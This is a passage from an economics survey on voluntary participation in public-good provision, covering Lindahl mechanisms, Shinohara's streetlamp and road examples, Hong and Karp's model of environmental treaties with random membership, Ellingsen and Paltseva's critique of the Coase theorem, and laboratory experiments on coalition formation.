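With another common utility function, x + β ln y, full participation fails for any number of agents. A participant in a Lindahl mechanism then pays exactly β. The agent with the lowest β raises its benefit by at most β ln 2, or about 0.69β, by joining. This is less than it pays, so it always prefers to stay out. If the group contains at least two agents of every type, no agent wants to join when all the others do.

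#### Mechanisms that are less demanding

Saijo and Yamato show that full participation can fail not only under Lindahl mechanisms but also when participants choose their own gifts, as in the standard model of private giving. When Ada and Ben each had 15 and gave 5, the product of Ada's private consumption and total gifts was 100. If she can commit to giving nothing before Ben decides, he gives 7.5 and her product rises to 112.5. She gains from staying out because Ben then gives more.

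A more general result covers any mechanism in which the existing participants don't pay more in total when another agent joins. In such a mechanism, each unit of money the newcomer pays adds at most one unit to the public good. If the others already provide so much that she values one more unit at less than its cost, she is better off keeping her money. Changing how the participants share the cost doesn't solve this problem.

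Saijo and Yamato note that if the designer of a mechanism could cancel the good unless everyone joined, each agent would compare joining with having nothing, and individual rationality would be enough to get everyone to take part. But if someone stayed out, the remaining agents would want to provide the good themselves, and the designer would need the power to stop them. A treaty that takes effect only when every country has signed faces this difficulty if the signatories can write another treaty among themselves.

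*Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) examines random participation in the same kind of economy. In its example, two identical agents each have an endowment of 10 and a weight of 0.7 on private consumption. If both join an efficient mechanism, each gets a payoff of 6.68. If only one joins, the participant gets 5.43 and the outsider gets 6.97. An agent that stays out therefore gets 0.29 more than it would by joining if the other agent joins, but 5.43 less if the other doesn't. As a result, each agent joins with 95 per cent probability in the symmetric equilibrium.

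If the joiners instead choose their own gifts, each gets 6.39 when both join, and the probability is 90 per cent. The efficient mechanism does better on both counts in a pair, but with enough agents and a sufficiently valuable public good, letting people choose their gifts can produce more of the good and higher payoffs. This is probably because participants who choose their own gifts give less as others join, so an unneeded participant loses less than in the efficient mechanism, where the payment doesn't fall.

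### One lamp or two

Agents in Saijo and Yamato's model rarely reach an efficient outcome, whereas three of the six households can reach one by buying a pump. *The Possibility of Efficient Provision of a Public Good in Voluntary Participation Games* (Shinohara, 2007) explains the difference by allowing the group to buy a second unit.

With a single project, an efficient equilibrium always exists, even if agents value the project differently and share its cost in proportion to their benefits. The joiners must together value the project at more than its cost, and it must no longer be worth buying if any one of them leaves. Each joiner then risks losing the project by leaving.

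Some of these equilibria also survive if groups of agents can change their plans together and pay one another. In an example from Shinohara, a project costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two large agents and 4 to a small one. If the two large agents join, they pay 5 each. One of them could pay the small agent to take its place. The small agent would then pay 3.33 of the cost and the remaining large agent 6.67, so the two who switched would save 1.67 between them. The stable arrangement is for one large agent to join with the small one, whose combined benefit of 12 is the smallest that covers the cost. If agents are identical, a switch like this saves them nothing.

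Now suppose four neighbours can buy up to two streetlamps at 1 each. With Shinohara's numbers, the first lamp is worth 2 to each neighbour and the second 0.8. The neighbours who join choose the number of lamps that is best for them and split the cost equally.

| Joiners | Lamps | Payoff to each joiner | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
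| 3 | 2 | 2.13 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 | – |

Two lamps are efficient, and two joiners would buy them. But if one leaves, the other still buys the first lamp. The one who leaves saves 1 and loses only the second lamp, which is worth 0.8 to them. In every pure equilibrium, exactly one neighbour joins and there is one lamp. The group's total payoff is 7 instead of 9.2, and all four would be better off if they all joined.

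Efficient participation requires that, if one joiner leaves, the rest buy no lamps. If it takes p identical joiners to buy both lamps, then, apart from a borderline case, the second must be worth more than (p − 1)/p as much as the first. With two joiners it must be worth more than half as much, and with ten, more than 90 per cent. The second lamp in the example is worth only 40 per cent as much as the first, which is too little in either case. Since later units usually add less, efficient provision becomes unlikely when it depends on many agents. In Saijo and Yamato's model, where agents can buy any quantity, a single departure removes only part of the good.

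Whether an agent takes part depends on how much of its own benefit it would lose by leaving, and that loss doesn't always depend on the number of units. In *Participation and Demand Levels for a Joint Project*, Shinohara (2012) gives the example of three cities along a planned road from a metropolis. The nearest city needs only the first segment, the next needs two, and the farthest needs all three. A city gains nothing until the road reaches it and nothing more from a longer road. An efficient equilibrium exists because the participants can be chosen so that if any one of them left, the road would no longer reach it. If a city instead gets some benefit from a shorter road and more from a longer one, every equilibrium may be inefficient, as with the lamps.

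### Environmental agreements

Economists have applied the two-stage game most often to treaties that limit pollution. *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) uses a standard version based on the linear game. Each of N countries can cut its emissions by one unit at a cost of c. Each cut is worth 1 to every country, and c is between 1 and N, so no country cuts on its own, although all would gain if every country cut. Countries first decide whether to sign an agreement. Members must then make the cut if that is best for them as a group. Each member bears its own c, unlike the households with the pump, which share a fixed bill.

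In an agreement with m members, each member's emissions cut is worth m to the group, so the members cut emissions if m is at least the cost, c. Let k be the smallest whole number that is at least c. If c is 3.2, k is 4, and four members each gain 4 − 3.2 = 0.8. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting emissions, so nobody leaves. A fifth member would bear a cost of 3.2 to gain an extra benefit of 1, so nobody else joins.

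Lower costs therefore reduce participation in the pure equilibrium. If c falls from 3.2 to 1.2, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, and the other two leave. With twenty countries, the world's net gain falls from 67 to 38, even though the gain from full cooperation rises from 336 to 376. Hong and Karp describe the literature's view as pessimistic, because such agreements achieve the smallest share of the possible gain when that gain is largest. All countries act only when c drops below 1, and then they don't need a treaty.

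#### Random membership

Hong and Karp doubt that a model should predict exactly how many countries sign and yet be unable to say which. They cite Benedick, a former American negotiator of environmental treaties, who stressed how often negotiations produce surprises. If each country instead joins with the same probability, a country is indifferent when

(k − c) × Pr(exactly k − 1 others join) = (c − 1) × Pr(at least k others join).

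The left-hand side is the expected gain from making the agreement effective, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from joining one that would have been effective anyway. For twenty countries, this gives:

| Cost of the cut (c) | Countries that act, pure equilibrium | Chance that each joins | Average number that act, mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2 | 22% | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 14% | 2.5 |
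| 1.9 | 2 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 2.1 | 3 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 3.2 | 4 | 7% | 0.2 |

Random membership produces much less action than the pure equilibrium at most costs, except when costs are only slightly above 1. At those costs, an extra member loses almost nothing by joining, so countries join often. Hong and Karp show that when costs are low enough, participation is high and the free-rider problem nearly disappears.

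While the cost c stays between two consecutive whole numbers, lowering it always raises participation. But as c approaches a whole number from below, the gain to a pivotal country approaches zero, and so does the chance that any country joins. Just above that number, the agreement needs one more member, and a pivotal country again gains almost 1. A fall in the cost from 2.1 to 1.9 therefore cuts the average number of countries that act from 0.9 to 0.04.

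Hong and Karp add an earlier stage in which countries can invest to lower the cost of contributing for everybody, for example through research into cleaner technology. In the pure equilibrium, more investment reduces membership and may leave every country worse off. In the mixed equilibrium, more investment raises both participation and welfare under some conditions. If research lowers the cost of contributing from 3.2 to 1.2, for example, the expected world gain rises from 3 to 48, before subtracting the cost of the research. The case for research therefore depends on how countries decide whether to sign, and on whether the cost of contributing ends up close to 1 or just below a larger whole number.

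### Is staying away really an option?

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give two objections that a defender of the Coase theorem could make to Dixit and Olson. First, the theorem assumes well-defined property rights, but the owners of a non-excludable good have no right to keep others out. Second, Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, so it isn't obvious why agents who can bargain over everything else can't coordinate on one of them.

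Ellingsen and Paltseva then gave an example that avoids both objections. Two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Whoever pays for the cable can refuse to share it. If both families negotiate at the start, they buy the high-quality cable and gain 8 each.

Suppose instead that one family refuses to discuss the purchase. The other buys a cable and later sells access to it, and the two split the value of that access equally. The buyer gains 5 from the cheaper cable and 4 from the better one, so it buys the cheaper one. The family that refused gains 10. Each family would therefore rather stay away if the other will buy, and in both pure equilibria the island gets the cheaper cable, for a total gain of 15 instead of 16.

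The loss is small, but it occurs even though the owner can exclude the other family. In the general model, when outsiders can get a better deal later, the group that invests is smaller and the good it provides is of lower quality.

Ellingsen and Paltseva question the definition of voluntariness that produces this result. Under that definition, an agent can commit itself to ignoring other people's offers for as long as it likes, which they consider uncontroversial, but it can't make an offer of its own while it does so, which they consider debatable. On the island, the family that planned to stay away could propose to pay 13.5 towards the better cable. It would then gain 10.5 instead of 10, and the other family would gain 5.5 instead of 5, so both would accept. The outcome would be efficient, although staying away would still give the first family a better deal.

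Paltseva and Ellingsen later analysed contract negotiations with both compulsory and voluntary participation in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. With two players, all the equilibria they consider are efficient in either case, but with more than two, voluntary participation makes all of them inefficient in some situations. Dixit and Olson's conclusion therefore seems too strong for pairs, but it holds for some larger groups, which matter most for public goods.

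#### Negotiating again

Another reply is that agents who reach an inefficient agreement have a reason to negotiate again. Ellingsen and Paltseva report that work by Bloch and Gomes and by Hyndman and Ray attributes many inefficient outcomes in models of group bargaining to limits on the contracts that agents can write or renegotiate.

The four neighbours with one streetlamp could hold a second meeting about buying another. The second lamp would cost 1 and be worth 0.8 to each of them, so two joiners could buy it for 0.5 each, and neither would want to leave. The group would then have both lamps and the full gain of 9.2.

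The prospect of a second meeting can also undermine the first. The neighbour who buys the first lamp ends with 1.8 if two others buy the second. If she skips the first meeting and another neighbour buys one lamp at the second, she ends with 2. The plan works only if she expects that she would still have to buy the lamp herself after skipping the first meeting. On the island, a family refuses the first negotiations only because it knows that it can buy access later. Renegotiation can restore efficiency when the early decision leaves gains that are still available. It helps less when that decision is irreversible, such as the purchase of a cheap cable.

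### Experiments with a sign-up stage

In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016), Hong and Lim tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory. Players first decided separately whether to participate, and then only the participants bargained over the public good. Hong and Lim used groups of different sizes and also tested whether communication before the game helped players coordinate.

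Groups fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson had predicted, but by less than the theory implies. The gap between the predicted and actual losses was greatest in larger groups, as it was in the volunteer's dilemma.

Hong and Lim found little evidence that communication helped players form an efficient group of participants, in contrast to the threshold experiment by van de Kragt and colleagues.

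*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports an experiment that compared ordinary voluntary contributions with several rules for forming coalitions. The results confirmed the theory's pessimistic predictions about voluntary coalitions. When all players had to join negotiations over the smallest contribution that everyone would accept, groups often came close to the social optimum.
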